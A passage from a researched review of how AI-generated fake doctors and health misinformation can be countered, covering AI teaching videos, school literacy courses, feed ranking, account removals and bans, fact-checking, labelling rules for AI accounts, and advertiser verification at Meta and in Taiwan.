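AI can also produce teaching materials. In *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 434 women with low literacy in Delhi. The researchers interviewed 12 local health workers and chose ten common false beliefs, such as that vaccines cause infertility. They wrote a script correcting each one and used Google's Veo 3.1 to make a 12-minute video from 93 short clips.

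The two versions of the video used the same Hindi script, but one featured "Ganga Devi", who looked like a health worker from the women's own community, and the other featured "Amy", who looked Western. Both introduced themselves as artificial health assistants. A third group of women saw no video. Interviewers asked all the women how far they agreed with the beliefs and scored their answers from −1 (complete belief in the misinformation) to +1 (complete rejection).

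| Group | Before the video | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Community presenter | 0.203 | 0.324 |
| Western-looking presenter | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| No video | 0.039 | – |

Rani and colleagues report that the community presenter reduced belief in misinformation by 30%. They calculated this by comparing her viewers' final score with that of the women who saw no video, as a share of the distance left to complete rejection:

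(0.324 − 0.039) ÷ (1 − 0.039) ≈ 0.30

But her viewers had scored higher before watching, which accounts for 0.164 of the 0.285 gap between the two groups. Measured from her viewers' own starting score, the video closed (0.324 − 0.203) ÷ (1 − 0.203), or about 15%, of the distance to 1. That is still a worthwhile change for a 12-minute video, and about twice the gain from the Western-looking presenter.

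Three weeks later, women who had watched the community presenter still scored 0.139 above their starting point. However, the researchers interviewed the comparison group only once, so they could not rule out that answering the same questions repeatedly had changed the women's answers. The women also learned less than the main result suggests. When interviewers asked differently worded questions about the same beliefs, a comparison of each woman's answers showed no improvement beyond what the questions' difficulty would predict.

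The community presenter's advantage was largest for beliefs that families enforce, such as the belief that infertility is always the woman's fault, and negligible for gaps in medical knowledge. One woman said she would hesitate to show the video to her husband and mother-in-law because they might feel she was "acting too clever". Someone in her position may need support from another person as much as accurate information.

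About half of the viewers thought the presenter was a real person, although she had introduced herself as artificial. The researchers had honest aims and checked the script with health workers, but a supplement seller could also use a familiar face and local speech, and could expect many viewers to overlook the same disclosure.

### Who gets taught, and at what cost

School courses reach young people, who are probably not the people most at risk from fake cures. A 15-year-old may not face a serious diagnosis for decades, and nobody has measured the effect of these lessons beyond a year. None of the trials described here recruited people because they were ill. A course for patients would have to reach them soon after a diagnosis, when they are frightened and short of time.

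There is little evidence on adults. The course in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* helped older people resist false news, which suggests that age itself is no barrier. But the APA's consensus statement describes a review of community health literacy programmes that found only seven suitable studies among 1,117 articles. The statement also warns that researchers may not have published disappointing results.

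Some formats can reach adults outside a classroom. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a trial that randomly assigned 250 American parents to listen or not listen to a story-based podcast about judging health claims. The podcast improved listeners' critical thinking about such claims and shifted their preferences towards treatments with better evidence. The paper also describes a study in which 483 WhatsApp users became better at identifying health misinformation after watching an educational video.

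Classroom teaching doesn't reach people who have left school early, and in Bihar 42% of students drop out before tenth grade. Amar and colleagues also enrolled only students from households that had expressed interest. The Informed Health Choices lessons helped boys more than girls, and students who read English poorly were less likely to pass. Whether these differences would widen health inequality depends on which people misinformation would otherwise have harmed.

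Video doesn't require reading, but people still need a way to watch it. In the Delhi study, 17% of the women could not use a phone at all and another 26% needed help, so the researchers brought the video to them on a laptop.

The Bihar course cost about $4.84 per student. UNESCO spent nearly $5 million on 26 media literacy programmes in 59 countries in 2022 and 2023, enough for about a million students at that price. Amar and colleagues estimate that the cost per student could fall below $1 if existing public school teachers taught the course and start-up costs were left out. But they hired their own teachers because those in Bihar's public schools were overburdened and often absent. Nobody has tested the cheaper version, and it may not work as well.

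A prebunking advertisement is far cheaper, at about 16 cents for each person who watched at least half of the Instagram video. However, it gets only a few seconds of attention, while the lessons provide six hours with a teacher. It would be fairer to compare the cost per person who avoids a harmful decision, but no study has measured this for either approach.

### From test scores to conduct

The Bihar study included two small tests of behaviour. Students entered a lottery and chose either a subscription to a credible newspaper or one to an entertainment magazine as their prize. They could also volunteer as "truth ambassadors", who would help local government correct false claims in a crisis. The course had no overall effect on these choices. Boys became more willing to act, but girls did not, perhaps because conservative norms make it harder for girls to take a public role. Girls had improved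 just as much as boys at judging stories, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the difference.

Chesire and colleagues used a test closer to everyday life. A year after the lessons, they asked ten randomly chosen students in each school to recall a health claim from the past week and assess it. Among students who correctly identified the claim and its basis, 62% of those who had taken the course judged its reliability correctly, compared with 42% of those who had not.

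The students then said whether they would follow the advice and why, and the two groups gave nearly the same reasons. The lessons had specifically warned against relying on personal experience, but it influenced 84% of the taught students and 90% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The taught students had learned to recognise a weak claim, but that judgement seemed to have little effect on what they decided to do.

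The Swedish students did not report using digital tools to check news more often after their workshop. In their Kenyan report, Chesire and colleagues conclude that a single course is unlikely to have large long-term effects on health behaviour. They recommend follow-up training and adding the ideas to the curriculum and examinations, partly because some students neglected lessons that would not be examined.

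Many people may already be able to tell true news from false but not use that skill. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that, when asked to judge accuracy, people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 SD. It suggests that changing people's motivation, or the environment in which they see news, may do more than further lessons in spotting falsehoods.

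Their argument applies less well to health. The false items were news stories that fact-checkers had already debunked, which may have been easier to judge than a plausible claim about insulin. People can also lack the knowledge they need to judge a health claim. In the Bihar comparison group, 55% of students believed that exorcism can cure snake bites, and they would not have learned from a prompt to think harder that a bite needs medical treatment.

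## Do changes to ranking and removal cut exposure?

Ranking and removal are meant to limit how many people see accounts like "Dr Alejandro Gómez", so that fewer people have to judge their claims. Platforms have used both measures against health misinformation for years, mostly against human-written posts about vaccines. None of the studies below tested AI-generated doctors, so their results apply to such accounts only by inference.

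### How a feed chooses what to show

Most platforms keep their ranking software secret, but X, formerly Twitter, published much of its own in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how it fills a user's "For You" feed. The software gathers about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows, and a simple model narrows the pool. A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to reply to each remaining post, repost it, like it and so on. Finally, the software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds the results:

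score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

Suppose 2% of users would reply to a sober post about blood pressure, 2% would repost it and 10% would like it. With weights of 13.5 for replies, 1 for reposts and 0.5 for likes, the post scores 0.27 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.34. A video about a miracle drink might get replies from 1%, reposts from 10% and likes from 40%. The video scores 0.135 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.435 and ranks higher. The formula has no term for accuracy, although X runs separate safety classifiers.

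This kind of ranking suits people who can make striking videos cheaply and often. If each video independently had a 1% chance of spreading widely, someone who posted 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A maker who uses AI loses little on the videos that fail and can copy any that succeed. The 1% is hypothetical, but Instagram's recommendations have carried some AI-generated doctors far beyond their own followers.

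Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking stage and tested it on posts from a collection of 40 million about the 2024 American election. They labelled posts by whether they linked to low-credibility sites or to mainstream news outlets. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts and 46% on mainstream ones. Low-credibility posts depend more on quick reactions, and the ranking formula lets reposts and likes make up for missing replies.

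Changing the ranking weights barely helped. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations, and about three-quarters of them widened the advantage of low-credibility posts. They got better results with a rule that shrinks a post's whole score if it is predicted to get few replies and quotes, however many likes are predicted. In the simulation, this rule cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8%, so a share of 22% would fall to about 20%. Expected engagement rose, which suggests that a platform could adopt the rule without losing business.

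The result comes from a simulator of one platform, with a smaller model than X's and posts that researchers had collected using election keywords. The labels describe the linked site rather than the claim in the post. When Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, the rule did not push misleading posts down any further than other posts. The rule might even help some fake doctors, because it treats replies as a sign of thought, and "Dr Alejandro Gómez" encourages replies by offering an ebook to anyone who comments with a single word.

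### What a lower position does

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, each with ten posts. They rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post in different places. Participants chose up to three posts they wanted to read. Moving a post from the top to the bottom half of the list lowered the odds of someone choosing it by about 40%. For example, if 30% of people would have picked it at the top, about 20% would pick it lower down. Few participants said position had influenced them.

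A post's position did not significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was. Downranking a fake doctor should therefore reduce his audience without making him less convincing to those who still see him. The 40% figure applies to a screenshot of ten posts, but a platform can push a video much further down than tenth place.

Platforms also have stronger measures, and each leaves the account's owner with different options.

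| Measure | What the platform does | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Downranking | Shows the post to fewer people | Keep posting, and send people a direct link |
| Removal | Deletes the post | Post a reworded version |
| Account ban | Closes the account | Open another one, without the old followers |
| Loss of earnings | Stops paying for views | Keep posting, and earn commission on supplements |

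None of the studies below tested loss of earnings by itself.

### Facebook's rules on vaccine posts

In March 2019, after several measles outbreaks, Facebook introduced its first vaccine misinformation policy, which relied on downranking rather than removal. Researchers at George Washington University collected posts from 172 anti-vaccine and pro-vaccine pages for six months before and after the change. Medical Xpress' *Facebook's vaccine misinformation policy reduces anti-vax information* (2022) reports that the policy moderately reduced likes on anti-vaccine content. Likes are a rough guide to exposure, since many people see a post without reacting to it.

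Facebook went further in November 2020, when it removed "Stop Mandatory Vaccination", one of its largest anti-vaccine pages. In December it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accounts that repeated them, and in February 2021 it extended the rule to all vaccines. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups until February 2022. It used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. The pro-vaccine pages and groups served as a comparison.

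| Type of page or group | Posts, compared with the forecast | Engagement, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% lower | 27% lower, not significant |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% lower | 33% higher |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 28% lower | 22% lower |
| Pro-vaccine groups | 15% higher, not significant | 9% higher, not significant |

Facebook's removals clearly reduced the number of anti-vaccine posts, but did not clearly reduce overall engagement (likes, comments, shares and other reactions) with anti-vaccine content. For anti-vaccine pages, the data are compatible with anything from a 72% fall in engagement to a 90% rise. Engagement in anti-vaccine groups increased, but not significantly compared with the change in pro-vaccine groups.

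The forecasts also used data from the year before vaccines became available. Interest in vaccines would probably have grown in 2021 whatever Facebook did, so engagement might have been higher still without the removals. The comparison with pro-vaccine pages only partly solves this problem, because a vaccination campaign may stir up opponents more than supporters.

Among the remaining posts on anti-vaccine pages, the odds that a post alleged severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines rose by 41%, and the odds that it promoted alternative medicine rose by 32%. Some of these claims were new, and fact-checkers had not yet debunked them.

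### How the content came back

The Facebook study suggests that the platform's structure helped people get around the removals. Only administrators can post on a page, but any member can usually post in a group, and a page can run its own groups. Anti-vaccine pages linked to one another, so a follower who lost one page could find another. After the removals, the odds that a post linked to another anti-vaccine page fell to 30% of the forecast, but the surviving pages still formed a single connected network.

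Facebook groups and pages posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, so copies remained if Facebook deleted one. This coordination fell to 41% of the forecast, and the removals split the network into separate clusters, but new groups then reconnected them. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which moderate much less and where Facebook couldn't remove anything, became about three times as common. A simulation by Broniatowski and colleagues matched the data best under the assumption that audiences had moved to the remaining pages and groups rather than lost interest.

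Whether fake doctors would recover as easily depends on why people watch them. Members of an anti-vaccine group had chosen to join it, and many would look for another. Someone whose feed happened to include an AI-generated cardiologist may never notice that he has gone. Removal might therefore work better against unpaid videos that reach people through recommendations than it did against organised groups. (Paid advertisements reach people by another route.)

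The makers, however, can quickly open new accounts. Replacing the audience is expensive, which is why someone could ask at least $30,000 for one verified Instagram profile. A ban would wipe out that value but do much less damage to a seller who already had ten other accounts.

### Twitter's bans

The best evidence that enforcement can work comes from politics. Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 500,000 active users and found that the bans reduced misinformation from the banned accounts and from people who had followed them. Many other users who spread misinformation also left voluntarily.

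The size of the effect of Twitter's bans on misinformation is unknown, because the bans coincided with the January 6th attack on the US Capitol and the extensive news coverage of it. In Miller and Hendrix (2024), *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, praised the research methods but warned that users often move to services such as Telegram or Gab. Misinformation could therefore increase on other services as it falls on Twitter.

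A later study of vaccine posts over a longer period reached a more pessimistic conclusion. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022. Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020. In March 2021 it added a "five strikes" rule, warning and eventually banning accounts that kept breaking the policy.

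Vaccine-sceptical communities' combined share of vaccine tweets rose from about 25% before the policies to about 60% by the end of 2022, and the sites they linked to became less reliable. The best-known American sceptics' share fell well below the forecast, which made the policy seem successful for that group. But their tweets drew 40% more retweets per follower than expected under the five-strikes rule, and other sceptical communities grew.

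These figures don't prove that the bans backfired. The sceptics' share could have risen because the other side posted less, and many people who had tweeted in favour of vaccines probably stopped once they were vaccinated. Vaccine mandates also gave sceptics new reasons to post. The researchers describe their results as associations and regard their evidence of a backlash against censorship as tentative.

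The two studies can both be right. McCabe and colleagues looked at banned users and their followers around the time of the bans, while the vaccine study looked at neighbouring communities for almost two years. A ban could quieten one group while others take up the subject. The effects of bans can also change over time. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) reports that users in its sample shared more ideologically extreme news just after the bans but later moved towards the centre. The study measured political leaning rather than false claims, but it shows why a study of a few weeks can mislead.

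Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rules on 23 November 2022, which allows a test of relaxed moderation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the impact of social media’s policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse*, used GPT-4o to classify tweets from the seven days before and after the change. The odds that a vaccine tweet opposed vaccination rose by 60%. For example, a 20% share of anti-vaccine tweets would rise to about 29%. Most of the increase came from retweets, but people also wrote more new anti-vaccine tweets.

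This suggests that the rules had some restraining effect, even though sceptical tweets had grown while they were in force. But a comparison of two weeks without a control group cannot separate the policy's effect from that of other changes under Twitter's new owner, such as the reinstatement of Donald Trump's account in the same month.

Bans would also be more useful if a few accounts did most of the damage. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* found that a small number of accounts produced and repeatedly spread much of the low-credibility vaccine content. It urges caution about banning public figures, because past bans set off disputes over free speech and sent users to other platforms. The free-speech concern hardly applies to invented doctors, who have no views of their own. But their makers can spread the same script across many small accounts, so each ban removes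 little of it.

### When ranking can matter

The platforms in these studies differ in how their users connect. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) simulated four simplified platforms to test whether these differences change the effect of ranking. One kept posts inside topic communities, like Reddit; one had pages, groups and friends, like Facebook; one had followers, like Twitter; and one let any post reach anybody, like TikTok. Each platform showed posts either newest first or most popular first, and every post had a quality score between −1 and +1.

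| Simulated platform | Average quality of posts seen, newest first | Average quality of posts seen, most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Facebook-like | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Twitter-like | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| TikTok-like | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Ranking by popularity made no difference on the Reddit-like platform and slightly improved quality on two others. On the TikTok-like platform, popularity ranking showed nearly everyone the same few early posts. The share of posts that anyone saw fell from 16.9% to 0.2%. Whether the posts people saw were good depended on luck, and their average quality ranged from −0.24 to +0.44 across ten runs.

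If real platforms behave like this, changes to ranking should matter most on TikTok and other feeds that recommend videos from strangers, where many AI-generated doctors reach viewers. Someone who posts hundreds of videos would also have more chances for one to become popular early. Saeed and colleagues conclude more broadly that the way a platform connects people has more influence than its ranking algorithm.

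The model's version of TikTok is crude. It ranks posts by total popularity, whereas real TikTok feeds differ from person to person. The model also has no moderators, advertisers or sellers with dozens of accounts. It helps explain why a ranking change that works on one platform might do nothing on another, but it can't predict how much a particular change would reduce exposure to fake doctors.

### Mistakes and appeals

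Removal can also take down good information. By February 2022, 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages in the Facebook study had disappeared, compared with 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages. Three of the eight pro-vaccine groups had also disappeared. A public health page may repeat a false claim to correct it, and software can easily confuse the correction with misinformation.

Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many legitimate videos, because most health videos are not fakes. Suppose a platform has a million health videos, 50,000 of them by fake doctors, and its software catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The platform would remove 45,000 fakes and 19,000 legitimate videos, so about 30% of the removals would be wrong. Downranking the same videos would do less harm, because followers might still see them and the makers would keep their accounts. But downranking is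 harder to notice, so a nurse whose views suddenly fell might not know there was a decision to appeal.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's automated systems have deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users can often appeal only through more AI. Punjabi Jagran (2026), in a Punjabi-language report, gives Meta's claim that wrong moderation decisions have fallen by more than 60%, but without the starting number, it is impossible to say how many remain.

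Platforms also fail to remove some fakes. TikTok, for example, first ruled that the fake videos of Professor Taylor-Robinson broke no rules. A stricter threshold would catch more such videos but also remove more real ones. When a video shows a real doctor, a platform can reduce both errors by asking the doctor whether it is genuine.

### The retreat from fact-checking

Removal and downranking depend on someone deciding which claims are false. Facebook and Twitter once used algorithms to find doubtful articles and outside fact-checkers to assess them. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its partnership with fact-checkers in the United States with community notes, a system that X already used. Users write short corrections, which appear prominently if people from across the political spectrum rate them as helpful.

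Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans, led by Cameron Martel of Johns Hopkins University, that tested the kind of warning labels Meta gave up. Fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. Sharing fell by more than 16% even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. The experiment used headlines, not AI-generated videos in a feed.

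Community notes have some advantages. Martel and colleagues also found that people could trust a panel of ordinary users as much as experts, or more, if the panel was large, politically balanced and had discussed the question. But a note requires one viewer to spot the problem and others to rate the correction, so videos of an AI-generated healer may never get one if they mostly reach admirers. Notes also depend on agreement between political opponents, which is an odd way to judge health claims such as those about soaking your feet in hydrogen peroxide.

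AI may be drawing people away from writing notes. Submissions on X dropped substantially around when the platform launched its Grok chatbot as a fact-checking account in March 2025, although the timing could be a coincidence. In one study that Glauser cites, Grok and another AI system, Perplexity, mostly agreed with community notes, but they judged between 21% and 28% of the posts marked misleading in the notes to be true. Martel thinks AI is well suited to answering myths that experts have already debunked, which include most of what fake doctors say, but he sees "no corporate will to invest heavily" in such work.

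### New rules for AI accounts

Platforms have done less about false claims, but in 2026 they began to do more about undisclosed AI. In July TikTok said it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about medicine, finance and politics (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). This comes closest to a rule aimed at AI-made health accounts, but testing detection is still some way from enforcement.

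At the end of August, Instagram said it would demote AI-generated influencers who do not clearly label their accounts. Bell (2026), in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, notes that the platform was not cracking down on other kinds of low-quality AI content. On 2 December, Meta went further and announced that Facebook and Instagram would limit the reach of realistic AI images, video and audio that lack a label. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, explains that Meta will notify the creators, who can add the label or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer be recommended to new people. Facebook will also mark pages built around an AI-generated person as an "AI-generated Page".

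Losing recommendations could hurt fake doctors badly, since many of them depend on viewers who don't follow them. Meta's approach also avoids some of the usual errors, because Meta doesn't have to decide whether a health claim is true, and wrongly penalised creators keep their accounts. But Meta still has to detect the unlabelled videos, and it announced the rule so recently that nobody knows how often it will succeed.

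Companies' enforcement figures are a poor measure of exposure. *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's American business removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and blocked nearly 65 million attempts to create spam accounts. Those totals cover every subject, not only health, and an account that TikTok deletes on its first day may never have had a viewer.

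The new Meta rule also permits any health claim that comes with a label. One Facebook post that Maldita.es reported in September 2026 claimed that mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 cause "turbo cancers", the sort of claim that Facebook had promised in December 2020 to remove. An AI-generated doctor could repeat that claim and still comply with the disclosure rule if the post had the right label. Labels also don't always inform viewers, since some people thanked "Emilio Vega" as a doctor despite the label.

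## Do advertising restrictions work?

A platform can act earlier against an advertisement than against an unpaid post, because the advertiser must submit and pay for it before anyone sees it. The platform can ask who is buying, what they are selling, and whether the doctor in the video agreed to appear. But it earns money from every advertisement it accepts. Almost all the evidence on such checks concerns investment scams or vaccine stories from before generative AI, so applying it to AI-generated doctors requires inference.

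### How a seller buys an audience

A seller usually needs only a user account to advertise on Facebook or Instagram, and opening one takes an email address or phone number, a name and a birth date. The seller uploads the advertisement and chooses the countries and kinds of people to show it to. 星島日報's *AI假醫師攻占社群平台 推銷保健品誤導消費者* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that advertisers using AI-generated doctors and wellness experts to sell supplements mostly targeted middle-aged and older American women.

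Software then reviews the advertisement and enters it in an automated auction for places in people's feeds. Reuters reported in 2025, from internal company documents, that Meta's software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be a fraud before the bidding. Meta bans advertisers it rates as at least 95% likely to be frauds and charges other suspects more, which it calls a "penalty bid".

Suppose a supplement seller pays $8.25 per thousand showings, the rate for the British prebunking campaign on Instagram, and makes $40 on each order. The seller would break even with one order per 4,850 showings. If a penalty doubled the price, the seller would need one per 2,425, which would stop the weakest advertisements but not one with a very convincing fake doctor. People who click on a scam, such as a false diabetes cure, are also likely to see more scams, because Meta's software matches advertisements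 to people's interests.

Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the process in November 2025 with advertisements promising a 10% weekly return on investments. Meta's software often shuts down suspicious advertisements immediately, as he confirmed in an early test. He then bought access to specially protected accounts through advertising agencies. Each account cost him $30 or less to set up, plus commission. He told the agencies he intended to break the rules. Meta began approving the advertisements within 20 minutes of his submitting them, and they reached more than 20,000 people. Meta later deleted its public directory of partner agencies and said it was reviewing some of them.

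A platform could place a check at several points in this process.

| Check | What the platform asks | What it could stop | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is paying? | A banned seller who returns under a new name | A seller with genuine papers or good forgeries |
| Licence | Does the seller hold the licence this product needs? | An unlicensed clinic or pharmacy | Products that need no licence, as many supplements don't |
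| Product claim | What evidence supports the claim? | A promise to cure cancer | A hint that medicines are unnecessary |
| Use of a face | Did this person agree to appear? | A deepfake doctor | An invented expert |

A seller can pass three of these checks and still mislead patients. *「活化勝」廣告誇大療效挨罰890萬！食藥署怒點名、不忍了* (施, 2026) reports on a Taiwanese probiotic whose advertisements, on television and elsewhere, claim that it can reverse kidney disease. The doctor who endorses it is real and appears under his own name, and only a check of the claim itself would have caught the advertisements. Local health authorities have fined the company NT$8.9 million since 2024, but the advertisements have continued.

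### Facebook's ban on fake-news advertisers

In November 2016 Facebook stopped accepting advertisements that linked to fake-news sites. It was responding to criticism about the American presidential election, so the timing was unrelated to health. *Fake News and Advertising on Social Media* (Chiou and Tucker, 2018) used the ban to test whether advertising had helped spread false stories about childhood vaccines. One advertisement from the time linked to an article that called vaccines "neither safe, nor effective".

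They searched Hoaxy, a database of stories from unreliable sites, for the names of common childhood vaccines. For each story, they recorded the number of shares on Facebook and on Twitter, which had not changed its advertising rules. They then compared the change on one platform with the change on the other:

(Facebook shares after the ban ÷ Facebook shares before) ÷ (Twitter shares after ÷ Twitter shares before)

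For example, suppose the average story got 1,000 Facebook shares and 20 tweets before the ban, and 200 shares and 16 tweets after it. Facebook shares fell to 0.2 of their earlier level and tweets to 0.8, so the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing by the Twitter figure removes the part of the decline that happened on both platforms, perhaps because people had lost interest in vaccines.

Chiou and Tucker's estimate was also about 0.25, meaning that sharing on Facebook fell by about 75% relative to Twitter, with a margin of error from about 40% to about 90%. The estimate was the same when they compared shares of the same story on the two platforms. Facebook sharing had not been falling relative to Twitter in the months before the ban.

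In another, less reassuring check, they repeated the analysis with stories about common childhood conditions, such as ear infections, which they expected the ban to affect less. Sharing of these stories fell by about 45%, which was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the ban had no effect on them. But with only 186 observations, the true fall could have been as large as the one for vaccines. In that case, something other than vaccine advertising may have changed on Facebook. The company also began working with outside fact-checkers around this time, and the comparison can't separate the effect of fact-checking from that of the ban.

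Chiou and Tucker's study used 354 observations, half from each platform, and they did not know which stories anyone had paid to promote. They give inconsistent figures for the proportion of stories published after the ban, nearly 20% in the text and 64% in a table. They measured how often stories were shared, so they can't say how many parents saw them or decided against a vaccine.

Even so, the result suggests that a paid advertisement can prompt unpaid sharing, so blocking it also prevents those shares. This may apply less to supplement advertisements, since people are probably less inclined to share a shop's sales video than an alarming news story.

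### What Meta's staff calculated

In late 2024, Meta staff projected that about 10% of the company's revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, according to the Reuters articles on the Pulitzer Prizes site. The total includes banned medical products, but Reuters gave no separate figure for health. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

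Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents presented "a selective view". He called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected one. The true share may therefore be well below 10%, but outsiders can't calculate it.

The documents help explain why Meta did not act faster. Its staff expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements, but the company was earning $3.5 billion every six months from those with the highest legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure. In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take measures that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

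Meta's staff also estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion, according to another Reuters article, republished by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management. They thought Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking unverified advertisers, which would have been about $7.9 billion in 2024. They believed the company could introduce verification in any country within six weeks. Google chose to start verifying its advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them.

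In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29%. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Verifying everybody would not necessarily halve the problem, because dishonest sellers have more reason to avoid the check. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools, and that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

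AI can also weaken the identity check. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese advertising business found that sellers use AI tools to forge documents in case Meta asks for them. The sellers also buy or rent other people's accounts, which lets them avoid the check.

The share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned content fell when the company enforced its rules and rose again when it stopped. Meta staff calculated that scams, illegal gambling and other banned content accounted for about 19% of this revenue. The victims included shoppers in Taiwan who had bought bogus health supplements. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and resumed admitting new Chinese agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. There was no comparison group, but the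 team's work probably caused much of the fall, since the share rose again after the team was disbanded.

### Taiwan's fall of more than 90%

In 2023 Taiwan ordered platforms to verify people who advertised financial products. Meta asked for more time, and its response did not satisfy regulators. According to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, a broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, came into force on 31 July 2024. Under the new rules, large platforms must verify all advertisers. Meta's staff said regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

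In late 2025, the Taiwanese government told Reuters that stricter rules had reduced investment scam advertisements by 96% and impersonation scam advertisements by 94%. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) gives newer figures.

| Advertisements the ministry detected | Peak week in 2024 | Average week in June 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk financial and investment advertisements | 77,484 | 388 | 99% |
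| Identity impersonation | 38,139 | 670 | 98% |

Comparing the worst week of one year with an average week in another exaggerates the improvement, but only slightly here. Even if a typical week in 2024 had only a quarter as many investment advertisements as the peak week, the fall would still be 98%.

A bigger difficulty is working out what caused the fall in scam advertisements. While platforms were starting to verify advertisers, the ministry was scanning advertisements with its own AI system and running a public reporting site, which had received more than 1.1 million reports by July 2026. Platforms also have 24 hours to deal with a fraudulent advertisement once the authorities notify them, according to 蕃新聞's *被AI深偽冒名代言怎麼辦* (2026). In Meta's tests, verification cut scam advertisements by at most 29%, so the other measures, or the threat of fines, probably account for much of the rest of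 the fall.

The figures also depend on what the ministry can find. In Japan, according to the Reuters article in Carrier Management, Meta staff identified the words people used to search its public library of advertisements for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious results, partly so that regulators would not find them. Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta was also removing the advertisements from its platforms. There is no evidence that Meta did the same in Taiwan, but a count based on searches can fall faster than the number of scams people see.

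Police figures suggest a real but smaller improvement. King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwanese police recorded 43% fewer telephone and online fraud cases and 71% lower losses in July 2026 than in August 2024. These figures depend on victims reporting fraud, and they cover calls and messages as well as advertisements.

Neither of the ministry's categories measures false health claims. An advertisement with a deepfake doctor might count as impersonation, but most of the impersonated people seem to come from business and the media. According to police data reported by the Taipei Times (2025), about 59% of the scam advertisements that platforms had removed used business figures or tycoons, 25% used media or YouTube personalities and 2% used politicians. The other 13.5% includes any that used doctors.

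Taiwan regulates health advertising, but regulators still find many violations. Taipei's health bureau issued NT$26.28 million in fines for illegal advertisements in the first half of 2026, according to 三立新聞網's *半年違規廣告狂罰2628萬！網購減肥瘦身當心受騙 這款葉酵素吃最慘罰單*. Nearly 80% of the violations were online, and most of the illegal food advertisements promised weight loss or better skin. The bureau's figures don't show how many of these advertisements used AI.

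### Where the blocked advertisements went

A Facebook advertiser can target several countries at once. If Taiwan blocks the advertiser, Meta's software spends the same budget in the others. In March 2025 Meta staff wrote that the revenue from advertisements blocked in Taiwan had been "rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move too. Horwitz's unverified accounts could not advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, so he chose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil instead.

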